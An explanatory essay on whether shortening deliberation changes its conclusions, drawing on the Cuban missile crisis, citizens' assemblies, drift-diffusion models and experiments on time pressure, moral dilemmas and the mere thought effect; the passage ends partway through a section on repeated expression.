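# Does compressing deliberation time change its conclusions?

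## What it means to compress a deliberation

Deliberation is weighing reasons and evidence before reaching a judgment. One person can do it alone, or a committee or an assembly of citizens can do it together. Somebody usually wants it to take less time, such as a government facing a deadline or an organiser who can pay for two days of meetings but not six. Evidence can partly answer whether a shorter deliberation ends in the same judgment.

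The Cuban missile crisis is a famous case. On 16 October 1962 President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba, and he called together a group of advisers, later known as ExComm. On 28 October, the thirteenth day, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy chose his first response within the first five days. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, a digest of the official American record, military action was still the leading option on the evening of the 17th. The advisers began to explore a naval blockade on the 18th, and most of them thought it promising by the 19th. Kennedy settled on it on the 20th, with preparations for an air strike to continue in case one was needed.

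In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969), the president's brother and attorney general, wrote that if the group had had to decide in twenty-four hours, it would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far greater risks". The president had said much the same two months after the crisis, in the American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962). He recalled that about fifteen advisers had often changed their views over five or six days, and said that a choice on the first day would probably have been less prudent. He added that several members of Congress had suggested a different course when they saw the evidence on 22 October, but he thought that five days of the same discussion would have led them to agree with his decision.

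Robert Kennedy's memoir gives a flattering and unreliable account of his own part, in which he supports the blockade throughout. White (2007), in *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, checked the memoir against transcripts and minutes of the meetings. Kennedy wanted an invasion on 16 October, stopped talking about one on the 17th, came round to the blockade on the 18th and championed it on the 19th. On the 20th he wanted an air strike to follow if the Soviets kept building after a short wait, and on the 25th, with the blockade in place, he suggested bombing a missile base. The record fits his remark about the deadline fairly well, since he would probably have voted for an invasion on the first evening. It fits less well with the idea that extra days lead steadily towards caution, because his advice moved back towards force after the 19th.

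Still, one case cannot show that time was the cause. We can't rerun October 1962 with a one-day limit, and more than time separated the first day from the fifth. On the 18th the Central Intelligence Agency reported that some of the missiles were already operational, and the advisers began to consider how allies would react to an air strike. On the 19th two working groups wrote out the rival plans. Any of this could have changed opinions, and a group given the same intelligence and papers in one very long day might have changed its mind too.

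Robert Kennedy's sentence also combines two conditions, a one-day deadline and publicity, so it is a claim about secrecy as well as time. He added that "more than time is necessary", because a president needs advisers who disagree. Both brothers contrasted the crisis with the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, when the advisers had been practically unanimous and wrong. That contrast suggests that disagreement mattered at least as much as the number of days. The president's comparison with Congress has a similar weakness, because its members had missed the arguments as well as the five days.

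### Elapsed time and thinking time

Deliberation time in the missile crisis could mean either elapsed time or thinking time. *Elapsed time* is the clock or calendar time between first meeting a question and settling it, including breaks and nights. *Thinking time* is the part of elapsed time in which people actively consider the question. The advisers had about five days of elapsed time before the president chose the blockade. Their thinking time is harder to measure. On 19 October the meetings ran from eleven in the morning to seven in the evening, but an adviser could keep thinking about the problem in the car home.

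The difference between the hours of discussion and the number of days they are spread over is easier to see in public deliberation, because organisers set a timetable in advance. CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues*, a Stanford University report, describes an American event where people deliberated for twelve hours, either over a weekend or over a few weekday evenings.

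Events like this are called *mini-publics*. A group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, meets to learn about a public question and discuss it. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 of them between 1979 and 2023, in 28 member countries of the OECD, an association of mostly rich democracies. More than 80,000 people took part.

A *citizens' assembly* is a mini-public that usually meets over several weekends. Its members hear experts and interested parties, discuss what they heard, then vote on joint recommendations. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people and in fewer days.

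A *deliberative poll* usually lasts one weekend. The organisers survey a random sample of the population, send the participants balanced briefing papers, and bring them together to discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts. Then they repeat the survey. Participants answer privately and need not agree on anything. James Fishkin devised the format in 1988, and the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* reports more than 150 such polls since then.

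In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė calculated the average length of each format from cases collected up to 2020. The figures for citizens' assemblies are based on only six cases.

| Format | Members | Meeting days | Weeks from first to last meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 |
| Citizens' jury, spread out | 35 | 4.1 | 7 |
| Citizens' jury, consecutive days | 30 | 3.4 | 0 |
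| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 0 |

The two kinds of jury in the table meet for a similar number of days, but one finishes within a week and the other takes nearly two months. Some organisers spread the meetings out because they believe the gaps are crucial to learning.

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* sets a minimum of four full days in person for informed recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that the average across all formats is slightly lower, at 3.7 days over 6.6 weeks. In *How much time do people need for a public deliberation?*, Redman and Carson (2020) call for at least five full days, with two or preferably three weeks between sessions. They write from experience of running citizens' juries in Australia and say they knew of no research testing shorter against longer timetables. Researchers have since compared real assemblies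 of different lengths.

### Cutting, packing and speeding up

A hypothetical assembly of a hundred people must decide whether their city should ban cars from its centre. They meet for four weekends, one every four weeks. At seven hours a day, that makes 56 hours of meetings, with twelve weeks between the first weekend and the last. The city council, however, wants the answer sooner.

The organisers could compress the deliberation by *cutting* or *packing* it. Cutting leaves out material, discussion or thought. Dropping two of the four weekends, for example, would remove half the speakers and half the discussion. Packing keeps all the material and discussion but removes the gaps between sessions. If the organisers held the sessions on consecutive days, the members would still get their 56 hours, but in eight days instead of twelve weeks.

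*Speeding up* means carrying out the same steps faster. Software might sort the notes from every discussion table during a coffee break, a job that would take staff all night. In the most extreme case, AI models might play all hundred members and finish the whole argument in an hour. Hours would then no longer be a useful measure of how much thinking took place, and one would have to count the arguments raised and answered instead.

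In practice, compressing a deliberation usually also changes what can happen between meetings. Redman and Carson consider this time almost as important as the time in the room. Officials and outside experts use it to prepare answers to members' questions, while members digest what they have heard and talk to neighbours, so that they don't have to guess what other people think. Four meeting days on four separate weekends leave three gaps in which answers can come back, whereas the same four days held over two full weekends leave only one.

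An organiser who tries to fit the same deliberation into fewer days will often end up cutting some of it too. The assembly may reach a different result because its members' questions were never answered. Full weekends also deter some people from attending, so the group itself may differ.

### What counts as the same conclusion

"The same conclusion" can mean at least five things. In the loosest sense, the same side wins. In a stricter sense, opinions have the same spread, from strongly for to strongly against. It can also mean that the same people hold those opinions, that they hold them for the same reasons, or that they still hold them a year later.

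A process can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. The table below shows how the hundred members vote on the car ban after the slow assembly and after three faster ones. The numbers are invented, and the last column compares each member's vote with their vote after the slow assembly.

| Version | Strongly for | For | Against | Strongly against | Total for | Members on the other side |
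|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 60 | – |
| Fast A | 45 | 15 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 0 |
| Fast B | 10 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 60 | 40 |
| Fast C | 5 | 43 | 40 | 12 | 48 | 12 |

Fast A gives the same majority as the slow assembly, made up of the same people, but a mild disagreement has become bitter. Fast B matches the slow assembly in every total, although forty members have switched sides, twenty in each direction. Fast C reverses the decision, but 88 of the hundred members are on the same side as in the slow assembly. Someone who looks only at the result will accept B and reject C, even though B is a much worse match for where each person ended up.

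*The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*, a guide from the British public participation charity Involve, describes a 2000 Danish deliberative poll on joining the euro. At least a fifth of the members changed their minds more than once during the event. The overall totals don't show this, because support rose from 45 to 56 per cent and opposition from 37 to 43, which looks like undecided people making up their minds. If the organisers had stopped earlier, they would have recorded some of the members who switched as being on the other side.

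People who have already deliberated on a question cannot come to it fresh a second time, so an experimenter has to split a group at random, give one half the fast version and the other the slow version, and compare the results. This can show whether the majority view or the spread of opinions differs, but not what a particular member of the fast half would have thought after the slow version.

Reasons matter because they affect what people do next. A member who backs the car ban for the sake of clean air may drop it once every car is electric, while one who worries about children crossing the road will not. Robert Kennedy supported a blockade on both 19 and 20 October, but for different reasons. On the 19th he wanted to leave the Soviets room to pull back, and on the 20th he liked the blockade as a first step that would take the surprise out of a later air strike. White thinks the president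 might well have gone on to military action if he had followed the second line of advice. Involve points out that people also change their opinions under pressure to conform. A vote count cannot distinguish these people from those persuaded by a better argument.

A fast process could match a slow one on the closing day and still leave opinions that fade sooner. Checking for this requires surveying participants again later. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy, Lerner and colleagues examined participants' views a year after America in One Room, an event at which more than 500 registered voters discussed five national issues.

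### Different and worse

If a fast deliberation reaches a different conclusion from a slow one, the difference alone doesn't show that the fast conclusion is worse. Long deliberations have their own faults. By 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, some of the president's advisers were near exhaustion and the group could hardly communicate, according to Robert Kennedy.

Extra time may be useful even when it leaves the conclusion unchanged. Fishkin, whom Involve quotes, argues that an opinion that has survived serious counter-argument deserves more weight than the same opinion given without much thought.

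Judging the faster conclusion to be worse requires a standard independent of the slow process. That standard can be a correct answer, where one exists, or a fact discovered later. For questions about values, the best available standard may be the members' own judgment after they have seen what the fast version left out.

Graham Allison, a Harvard scholar of the Cuban missile crisis, described the likely result of a faster decision in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*. He wrote that Robert Kennedy had no doubt that a choice forced within 48 hours would have been an air strike and then an invasion. According to Allison, the Soviet commander in Cuba had about a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, unknown to the president, and would almost certainly have used them. If Allison is right, the faster decision would have been catastrophically worse. But the slower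 deliberation did not uncover those weapons. The advisers chose the safer course partly out of a general fear of escalation, which was better founded than they knew.

### Amount processed or time passing

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay about AI accelerating technological change, describes a version of the Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times faster and ends in 31 hours. According to the essay, history would take the same course if everything else sped up equally. But human thought and institutions do not speed up along with events, and the same problem applies to proposals to have AI compress centuries of moral reflection into a few years.

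The effect of compression on each part of a deliberation depends on whether that part relies on how much people process or on time passing. If it relies on the amount processed, packing does no harm, and neither does speeding up, as long as no step is skipped. If it relies on time passing, packing can change the result even though the members hear every speech and read every page.

A deliberation's schedule alone is not enough to tell which delays are necessary. An assembly that waits three weeks for a ministry's figures seems to need the three weeks, but it would not need them if the ministry replied within the hour.

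Robert Kennedy's change of mind could have come from further argument or from the passage of time. The comparison that moved him was made on the first day, 16 October, when George Ball, an under secretary of state, likened a surprise strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The same day, Kennedy passed his brother a note saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime leader, had felt when planning that attack. White thinks he meant it literally. Two days later, Kennedy was citing Ball's point as a reason against a strike. The advisers had kept arguing in between, but two nights had also passed, giving Kennedy's initial fury at the Russians time to cool. One long session might have been enough if the further argument changed his mind, but not if he needed the two nights.

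## How minutes of extra thought change a judgment

In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard psychological model of choice, further argument could have changed Robert Kennedy's mind, but two nights' rest could not. A person choosing between two options takes in evidence bit by bit and keeps a running total, which each bit moves towards one option or the other. On average the total moves towards the option that the evidence favours, but some bits move it the wrong way, for instance because the person misremembers a fact or thinks of the weaker arguments first. Psychologists first applied the model to quick judgments about sights and sounds (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, 2015), and later to choices between consumer goods.

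### Deciding under a deadline

Suppose a deadline stops the person at time T, and they choose whichever option is ahead at that moment. The chance that they choose the option the evidence favours is

Φ( (z + vT) / (s√T) )

- T is the time allowed.
- v, the *drift*, is how far the total moves per unit of time on average. Clear evidence gives a large drift and finely balanced evidence a small one.
- s, the *noise*, is how much the total jumps about at random.
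- z, the *starting lean*, is where the total stands before any evidence comes in. A negative z means that the person starts out inclined towards the other option.
- Φ turns the number in the brackets into a probability, using the bell curve. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(−1) is about 0.16.

By the deadline, the total averages z + vT, with a typical random error of s√T. If T becomes four times as long, the evidence term vT quadruples, the error only doubles, and the lean z stays the same. Given enough time, the evidence therefore outweighs both the error and the lean.

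With a drift of 0.2, noise of 1 and a starting lean of −1, the number in the brackets at T = 1 is −0.8, and the chance of choosing the option the evidence favours is about 0.21. The table shows how that chance changes with more time, alongside the chances for someone who starts with no lean and someone who starts out leaning towards that option.

| Time allowed (T) | Lean against the evidence (z = −1) | No lean (z = 0) | Lean with the evidence (z = 1) |
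|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Initial leanings influence judgments more when deadlines are short. If all hundred members of the car-ban assembly started out mildly against the ban, and the evidence favoured it, about 21 would vote for it at T = 1 and 79 at T = 25, so the earlier deadline would reverse the decision. By T = 100, the members' initial leanings would hardly affect the vote.

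In the last column, people whose first lean was right do slightly worse at T = 5 than at T = 1, even though the model's evidence is unbiased. A little thought exposes a correct hunch to noise before much evidence has accumulated to support it.

T in the formula is a proxy for the amount of evidence processed, and clock time matters only because people process evidence at a limited rate. A mind that takes in ten times as many bits of evidence per minute, each as noisy as before, reaches 0.79 at T = 2.5 instead of T = 25. The same would hold for an AI model that is allowed more or less reasoning before it answers. The faster mind also needs its evidence to arrive faster, though, and an assembly member who thinks at ten times the normal speed still hears speeches at the normal pace.

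This result depends on three assumptions, and each can fail. The first is that the lean does not fade by itself, though anger might after a few hours away from the question. The second is that the drift does not depend on the lean, but people who mostly think up reasons for their own side can push themselves further towards it. The third is that the evidence keeps coming. Extra minutes add nothing once it runs out, and they make the wrong choice more likely if it is misleading.

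### When stopping early makes sense

Choosing when to stop thinking is different from being interrupted by a deadline. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out the best time to stop for someone who loses a little with every further moment of thought. That person should continue as long as the expected benefit of a better-informed choice exceeds the loss from the delay.

How extra thought changes a judgment depends on what the person knows at the outset. If they know that one option is better by a fixed amount, but not which one, they should choose once the evidence favours either option by a set margin, however long that takes. Their quick choices will then be right as often as their slow ones. But in ordinary life, people seldom know how much the options differ. Someone who still has no favourite after comparing two flats for a week has learned that the flats are about equally good and may as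 well pick one, whereas after a minute they would have learned very little and should keep comparing.

In this second case the required lead shrinks over time. Fudenberg and colleagues give an approximate formula for it. If the noise and the initial uncertainty are both 1 and each unit of time reduces the payoff by 0.05, the lead has to be about 5 after one unit, 2 after four and 1 after nine.

As a result, people who choose their own stopping time tend to be right more often when they decide quickly. Easy questions produce a clear lead early, while hard ones take longer, until the person settles for a small lead. When an experimenter sets the time, however, everybody does better with more of it. Fudenberg and colleagues cite older experiments that fit both patterns. Slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when the experimenters rewarded speed. *Speed,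 Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) reports chess results that also fit the version in which players don't know how much better one move is than another.

So the fact that quick deciders are often right doesn't justify hurrying people. An assembly that agrees by its second weekend, and would have kept going if it hadn't, may have had an easy question. If the city council sends members home after two weekends while they are still learning, it imposes a deadline that favours their initial leanings. Members can also misjudge when to stop. The finding that quick choices are often right depends on people starting with roughly correct beliefs about how much the options might differ, and someone who wrongly thinks a question is trivial will stop too soon.

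### Hurried answers to moral dilemmas

To test how deliberation time affects judgment, an experimenter has to control it. Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, gave 67 psychology students in Basel ten dilemmas about harming one person for the benefit of others, such as throwing someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. One group had to answer within eight seconds of reading each dilemma, while the other had to wait three minutes before answering.

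Suter and Hertwig tested a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. Greene proposed that the thought of hurting someone with your own hands sets off a quick emotional "no", which a slower calculation of lives saved can then override. Hurried people should therefore say "no" more often, but only when the dilemma provokes that reaction. In three dilemmas where the victim's death was the means of saving the rest, the hurried students said "no" 52 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for those who waited. Suter and Hertwig found no reliable difference in the other seven dilemmas.

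They repeated the experiment with 80 students and no time limits, asking half to answer quickly and half to think for as long as they liked. The quick group took about four and a half seconds on average and the others twelve. The results were almost identical to those of the earlier experiment, at 50 and 32 per cent. If the effect is real, seven or eight more seconds of thought changed the students' judgments as much as three minutes did.

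Another group of 34 spent three minutes on a distracting task before answering, and said "no" 31 per cent of the time, matching the students who had spent the three minutes considering the question. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought continued during the distraction. The first reaction may also have simply faded, in which case the passage of time caused the effect that the model attributes to evidence. The comparison is too small to show which explanation is correct.

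A much larger experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) gave four dilemmas to 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait at least that long. Participants approved of sacrificing one person to save more in 48.6 per cent of the hurried answers and 45.3 per cent of the delayed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

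The averages hide movements in both directions. In the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five workmen from a runaway trolley is to push a large stranger into its path, 25 per cent of the hurried group approved of pushing him, compared with 15 per cent of the delayed group. Greene's theory predicts the opposite. More guessing under time pressure could explain this result, because it would bring the figure closer to half, but it can't explain the result in the milder version, where flipping a switch diverts the trolley towards one workman. There, haste raised approval from 59 to 66 per cent, further from half. In the lifeboat dilemma, approval was slightly lower in the hurried group (46 per cent) than in the delayed group (51 per cent), as Suter and Hertwig would expect.

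The two experiments also applied time pressure differently. Suter and Hertwig's students took about 27 seconds to read a dilemma, and their eight seconds to answer began after that. In the larger experiment, the 35 seconds included reading time, which left a typical reader a similar few seconds to decide. But the delayed group could answer as soon as the 35 seconds were up, so some of its members may have thought for hardly any longer than the hurried ones. Tinghög and colleagues did check that time pressure made people more intuitive, using a puzzle about jellybeans, but in a separate session with limits of 7 and 20 seconds. Their result is good evidence against a large effect from a few extra seconds of thought, but weaker evidence about the effect of three minutes.

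Other studies have been no more consistent. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* lists studies in which time pressure made people less willing to sacrifice one person for many, made them more willing, or had no effect. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critical review of Greene's theory, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) conclude that there is only weak evidence that people reject the sacrifice quickly and accept it more slowly. They also object to treating every "yes" as the result of calculation and every "no" as the result of emotion or a rule, since people can reach either answer in other ways or by mistake.

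They prefer a model much like the one above. People gather evidence about how much they value each group of lives, and a reluctance to act biases them from the start in cases like the footbridge. Cohen helped develop this theory, so their review is not a neutral comparison. Their version makes exact predictions about choices and response times, and they report that it accounts for over 90 per cent of the variation in their experiments. The model doesn't easily explain why haste made people *more* willing to push the stranger, because a short deadline should strengthen a bias towards doing nothing.

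One experiment fits the accumulation model rather well. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) varied the number of people saved by one death from five to 500. Making people remember a pattern of dots while they decided, or hurrying them, reduced approval when five lives were at stake but not when 500 were. Critics replied that the number of lives made no difference to people who had neither the memory task nor time pressure, and took this as evidence against Greene's theory. Both observations make sense in the accumulation model, because strong evidence can overcome the lean quickly and weaker evidence can do so given more time. If 500 lives raise the drift in the earlier example from 0.2 to 2, the chance of overcoming the lean rises from 0.21 to 0.84 at T = 1, but hardly changes at T = 100, where it was already 0.97.

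### People who miss the deadline

Time limits create a problem of their own, as research on generosity showed. In Rand, Greene and Nowak's (2012) *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, people who decided faster were more cooperative. In one game, four anonymous players each received some money and could put any part of it into a common fund. According to Scientific American's *Human First Impulse Is Generosity*, players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait ten seconds. The obvious interpretation was that people are generous by instinct and become less so when they stop to think.

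*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 new runs of this comparison, with methods fixed in advance. Of the hurried players, 65.9 per cent missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of the delay group answered too soon. The result depended on whether the analysis included the players who broke these timing rules.

| Players counted | Original study | 21 replications |
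|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.37 |
| Only those who kept to the time rules | 15.31 | 10.37 |

The figures show how much more of their money the hurried players gave, in percentage points. Haste seems to make people considerably more generous if the analysis leaves out everyone who missed the deadline, but the effect disappears when they are included.

Excluding players who miss the deadline can create an apparent effect where none exists, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half the players always give 70 per cent of their money and the other half always give 30 per cent, whatever the time limit. The true effect of haste is then zero, and both the hurried and delayed groups give 50 per cent on average. Suppose also that the generous players find the choice easier and answer faster. Out of a hundred hurried players, 25 generous and nine less generous ones meet the deadline, and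 these 34 give 59 per cent on average. Almost everyone in the delay group manages to wait, so that group's average stays at 50. An analyst who drops the latecomers would report that the deadline raised giving by nine percentage points.

Counting everyone avoids this problem but dilutes any real effect of time pressure, because two-thirds of people escape the pressure. Dilution alone doesn't explain why the replications failed to reproduce the original finding, however. A ten-point effect confined to the third who answered in time would still produce a difference of about three and a half points across the whole group, and the replications found a difference slightly below zero. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with a selection effect and no causal effect of time pressure.

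This problem is much smaller in the experiments on moral dilemmas. In Suter and Hertwig's study, only three students failed to answer in time, each on a single dilemma. A deadline that nearly everyone can meet makes the comparison more reliable, but it puts less pressure on people.

### Answering the same question twice

Bago and De Neys (2019) asked people to judge the same moral dilemmas twice, first in a rush and then at leisure. Quinlan and Cohen report that people favoured saving the larger group both times in about 74 per cent of the pairs of answers, and refused both times in 10 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the pairs went from refusal to approval, the change that thinking should produce under Greene's theory. Of the final answers in favour of the larger group, 87.5 per cent were the same as the first answer.

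In roughly five cases out of six, the extra thought didn't change the judgment. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys used the same method in seven studies of economic games and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*. More time may add little because people have already weighed the considerations within seconds. Or they may repeat their first answer because they have already given it.

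*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) could separate these explanations because it also included a group who answered only once, with no time limit. Its 1,635 participants judged whether news headlines were accurate. Those who answered twice had to give their first answer within seven seconds, about the time it takes to read a headline, while keeping a pattern of five dots in mind. Then they saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked to answer.

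Extra thought helped here, because people believed fewer false headlines when they reconsidered, while their belief in true ones stayed about the same. Participants favoured headlines that suited their own party, but by the same amount before and after reconsidering. This is evidence against the rival theory that people use thinking time to defend their political side, which would have made Democrats and Republicans disagree more.

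With headlines that went against their politics, people who had first given a rushed answer ended up believing more of the false ones and fewer of the true ones than people who had answered only once. Their first answers had made some of them less accurate. This effect did not appear for headlines that favoured their own side. An assembly that takes a show of hands before the first speaker might have the same problem, though nobody in this experiment had to answer in public.

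In the study by Bago and colleagues, people missed the seven-second limit in only 4.1 per cent of cases. The researchers had planned to drop answers from anyone who got the dot pattern wrong, but people who did well on the dots tended to score higher on a test of reflective thinking. Dropping the others would have skewed the sample towards reflective thinkers, so the researchers kept everyone's answers. The conclusions were the same either way.

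The difference between headlines and dilemmas probably arises because pausing over a false headline can turn up new evidence. A reader may remember that the politician in question was abroad that week, or notice that the story makes no sense, and such evidence tends to point towards the truth. Someone who pauses over the footbridge dilemma already has all the facts and only has to decide how much each one matters. People gave their first answers to the headlines under a time limit and while doing a memory task, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from extra time and how much from undivided attention.

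### Reflection with nothing new to go on

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether the order and wording of hard cases affect professional philosophers as much as other academics. They varied the order in which people saw several trolley cases. They also described a choice between two responses to a deadly disease in terms of either lives saved or lives lost, with the same outcomes. The philosophers had spent years on such cases, but their answers shifted with the order and wording as much as the other academics' answers did.

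Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The delay didn't reduce either effect. Participants who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the question were no less affected. In the accumulation model, the order of the cases acts as an initial bias whose influence should fade as evidence builds up, but it didn't fade, at least over a short pause. The philosophers may have found nothing new to consider because they had met most of the considerations years before, or the first case may have changed how they weighed the considerations in the second.

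*On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço, Alexander and Machery, 2021) tested whether careful reflection changes how people without philosophical training judge thought experiments. Philosophers often defend their own intuitions about such cases by saying that survey answers are hasty and would change with careful reflection. In five studies with more than 1,800 people, participants who were prompted to reflect carefully gave the same judgments as those who answered in the usual way. This is evidence against the idea that a minute of careful thought changes the verdict. It is little evidence about the effect of months of reading and argument, which bring in objections that a person would not have thought of alone.

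More material doesn't guarantee more deliberation either, because people may make up their minds before they reach most of it. Klein and O'Brien's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (2018) reports seven studies comparing how much information people expected to need with how much they used. In one, participants could look at up to 40 paintings in the same style. One group predicted that they would need to see about 16 to know whether they liked the style. The other group looked at the paintings one at a time and made up their minds after three or four. In another study, business students wrote as many short essays as they thought a hiring manager would read before forming an impression. On average, the students wrote 3.8 essays and the managers read 2.1.

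These were low-stakes choices, and Klein and O'Brien expect people to look at more evidence before sentencing a criminal or investing for retirement. People who say their minds are made up may also still be open to a later argument. The finding still matters for deciding how long a deliberation should last, because in the accumulation model a second day of speeches adds to T only for the members who are still weighing what they hear.

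People who stop early are sometimes right to do so. In another of the studies, participants guessed the winners of 20 US Senate elections from photographs of the two candidates. Klein and O'Brien had picked races in which the more competent-looking candidate usually won. Participants got about 15 right after seeing each pair of photographs for one second, and did no better after five. Another group could choose how long to look, but anything over a second cost them at least a fifth of their winnings. Sixty per cent of them paid for longer.

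## How thinking alone makes opinions more extreme

After thinking about something for a minute or two without learning anything new, people who were mildly for or against it tend to feel more strongly the same way. Psychologists call this the *mere thought effect*. The accumulation model assumes that a person's starting lean has no influence on the evidence that arrives later, and that assumption can fail here.

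The psychologist Abraham Tesser began studying how thinking alone makes opinions more extreme in the 1970s. *Structure on Attitude Polarization* (Gladding, 2008) describes an early experiment in which Sadler and Tesser played people a recording of a partner who either complimented or criticised them. Some listeners then thought about the partner, while a distraction kept the others from doing so. Those who thought about the partner liked the pleasant one more, and the unpleasant one less, than the distracted listeners did.

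Tesser and Conlee (1975) then varied the thinking time. According to Gladding, opinions grew steadily more extreme as thinking time rose from 30 to 90 seconds, and the increase in extremity was larger between 90 and 180 seconds, although that interval is also longer.

### From a leaning to a conviction

Tesser's explanation is that people bring their beliefs into line with their first feeling, and the feeling then strengthens to match the beliefs. Suppose a member of the car-ban assembly mildly favours the ban and thinks it over on the bus home. She recalls the cleaner air and quieter streets because they fit how she already feels. A shopkeeper has told her that the ban would "change the high street", and she takes this ambiguous remark as a hope rather than a warning. Then she remembers a neighbour who can't walk far, and decides that he could always take a taxi. By her stop, nearly everything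 she has in mind supports the ban, so she now favours it strongly even though she has learned nothing new.

Each of these steps has some experimental support. Tesser and Cowan (1975) asked people to judge someone from a list of either four or eight adjectives. Fowler (2007) reports in *Self Generated Attitude Change* that people with the shorter list came up with more descriptions of their own. Gladding adds that their opinions were more extreme after they had thought about the person. In 1977, Tesser and Cowan included an ambiguous adjective in the list, and people read it as praise if the person was likeable and as criticism if the person was dislikeable.

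The evidence for discounting comes from Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), who gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study on each side of the question. Both groups found the study they agreed with more convincing and came away with stronger views. They had new material to read, though, so thinking alone can't fully explain the change.

The result with four and eight adjectives suggests that shortening a deliberation by cutting material could make opinions more extreme, even if members think for just as long. If an organiser drops half the speakers but keeps the time for quiet reflection, members have less information and fill in more for themselves.

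Being able to see an object also limits how extreme people's opinions of it become. In another of Tesser's experiments, people thought about paintings that were either still in the room or had been removed. In both cases, their opinions became more extreme than those of people who were distracted, but the effect was larger when the paintings were gone. People who can still see a painting have a chance to notice when their opinion of it has become too extreme.

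### Counting one-sided reasons

A small calculation shows how a slight bias in what comes to mind can grow. Suppose that each reason a person recalls fits their initial leaning with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and that they side with the majority of the reasons. With n reasons, where n is odd, the chance that the majority fits the leaning is the sum of

C(n, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k)

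over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n. C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k reasons out of n. For five reasons the sum is 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078, or about 0.68.

| Reasons recalled | Chance that the majority fits the leaning | Average lead for that side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 25 | 0.85 | 5 |

The calculation is the same whether or not the leaning is right. If fifty members of the assembly lean towards the car ban and fifty lean against it, about 34 on each side will still hold their original view after recalling five reasons, and about 42 will after recalling 25. The vote is tied either way, but after 25 reasons the two camps are further apart, and each member can cite a longer list of arguments as proof of having thought hard.

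In the previous section's model, a similar build-up of evidence led people to the better answer because the evidence favoured it. Here it leads them back to the opinion they started with, though the two processes may feel identical to the person thinking.

The last column of the table assumes that people add up their reasons. If they average them instead, the balance stays at about 60 to 40 however long they think, and their opinions don't become more extreme. Tesser's account doesn't depend on adding, because the 60 per cent itself rises as people reinterpret and dismiss awkward facts.

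### More thoughts or more confidence

*A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect* (Tormala, Leone and Clarkson, 2011) proposes that time to think also makes people more confident in their thoughts, which can happen alongside the process Tesser describes. Two people with the same five reasons for a car ban could then end up with different opinions because one of them trusts those reasons more.

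In the first of their three experiments, confidence accounted for part of the effect by itself. In the second, some people had too much time to think, and their opinions became less extreme again. The third linked this reversal to the difficulty people had in retrieving thoughts when they had so long. Presumably the first few reasons come easily and the rest take effort, and people treat the effort as a sign that their case is weaker than they believed.

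The reversal is hard to explain by the number of supporting thoughts alone, since extra minutes should increase that number or at worst leave it unchanged. The reversal is therefore the best evidence for the confidence account. It also means that extremity can rise and then fall as thinking time increases, so a comparison of two thinking times is little guide to the effect of a much longer session.

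The two accounts differ on what happens when thinking speeds up. If only the number of thoughts matters, someone who thinks twice as fast will reach the same conviction in half the time. If confidence also depends on how easily thoughts come, ten reasons that arrive within a minute may be more persuasive than the same ten spread over an hour.

### Saying the same thing again

Opinions can also become more extreme without any new thoughts, if people state them often enough. In *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity*, Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) had 61 students say aloud how they felt about political issues such as gun control and nuclear power. Some issues came up once, others three or five times. The students then marked their opinions on a scale with 14 points on either side of neutral. Their opinions averaged 8.0 points from neutral on issues they had not discussed,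 7.8 on issues they had discussed once, and 9.1 on issues they had discussed five times.

The recordings suggest how this happens. As students repeated themselves, their answers tended to become shorter and less qualified, and also slightly more extreme, though neither trend was quite strong enough to rule out chance. For example, someone who first says "I'd support it if the buses improved" may say "I'm for it" by the fifth time.

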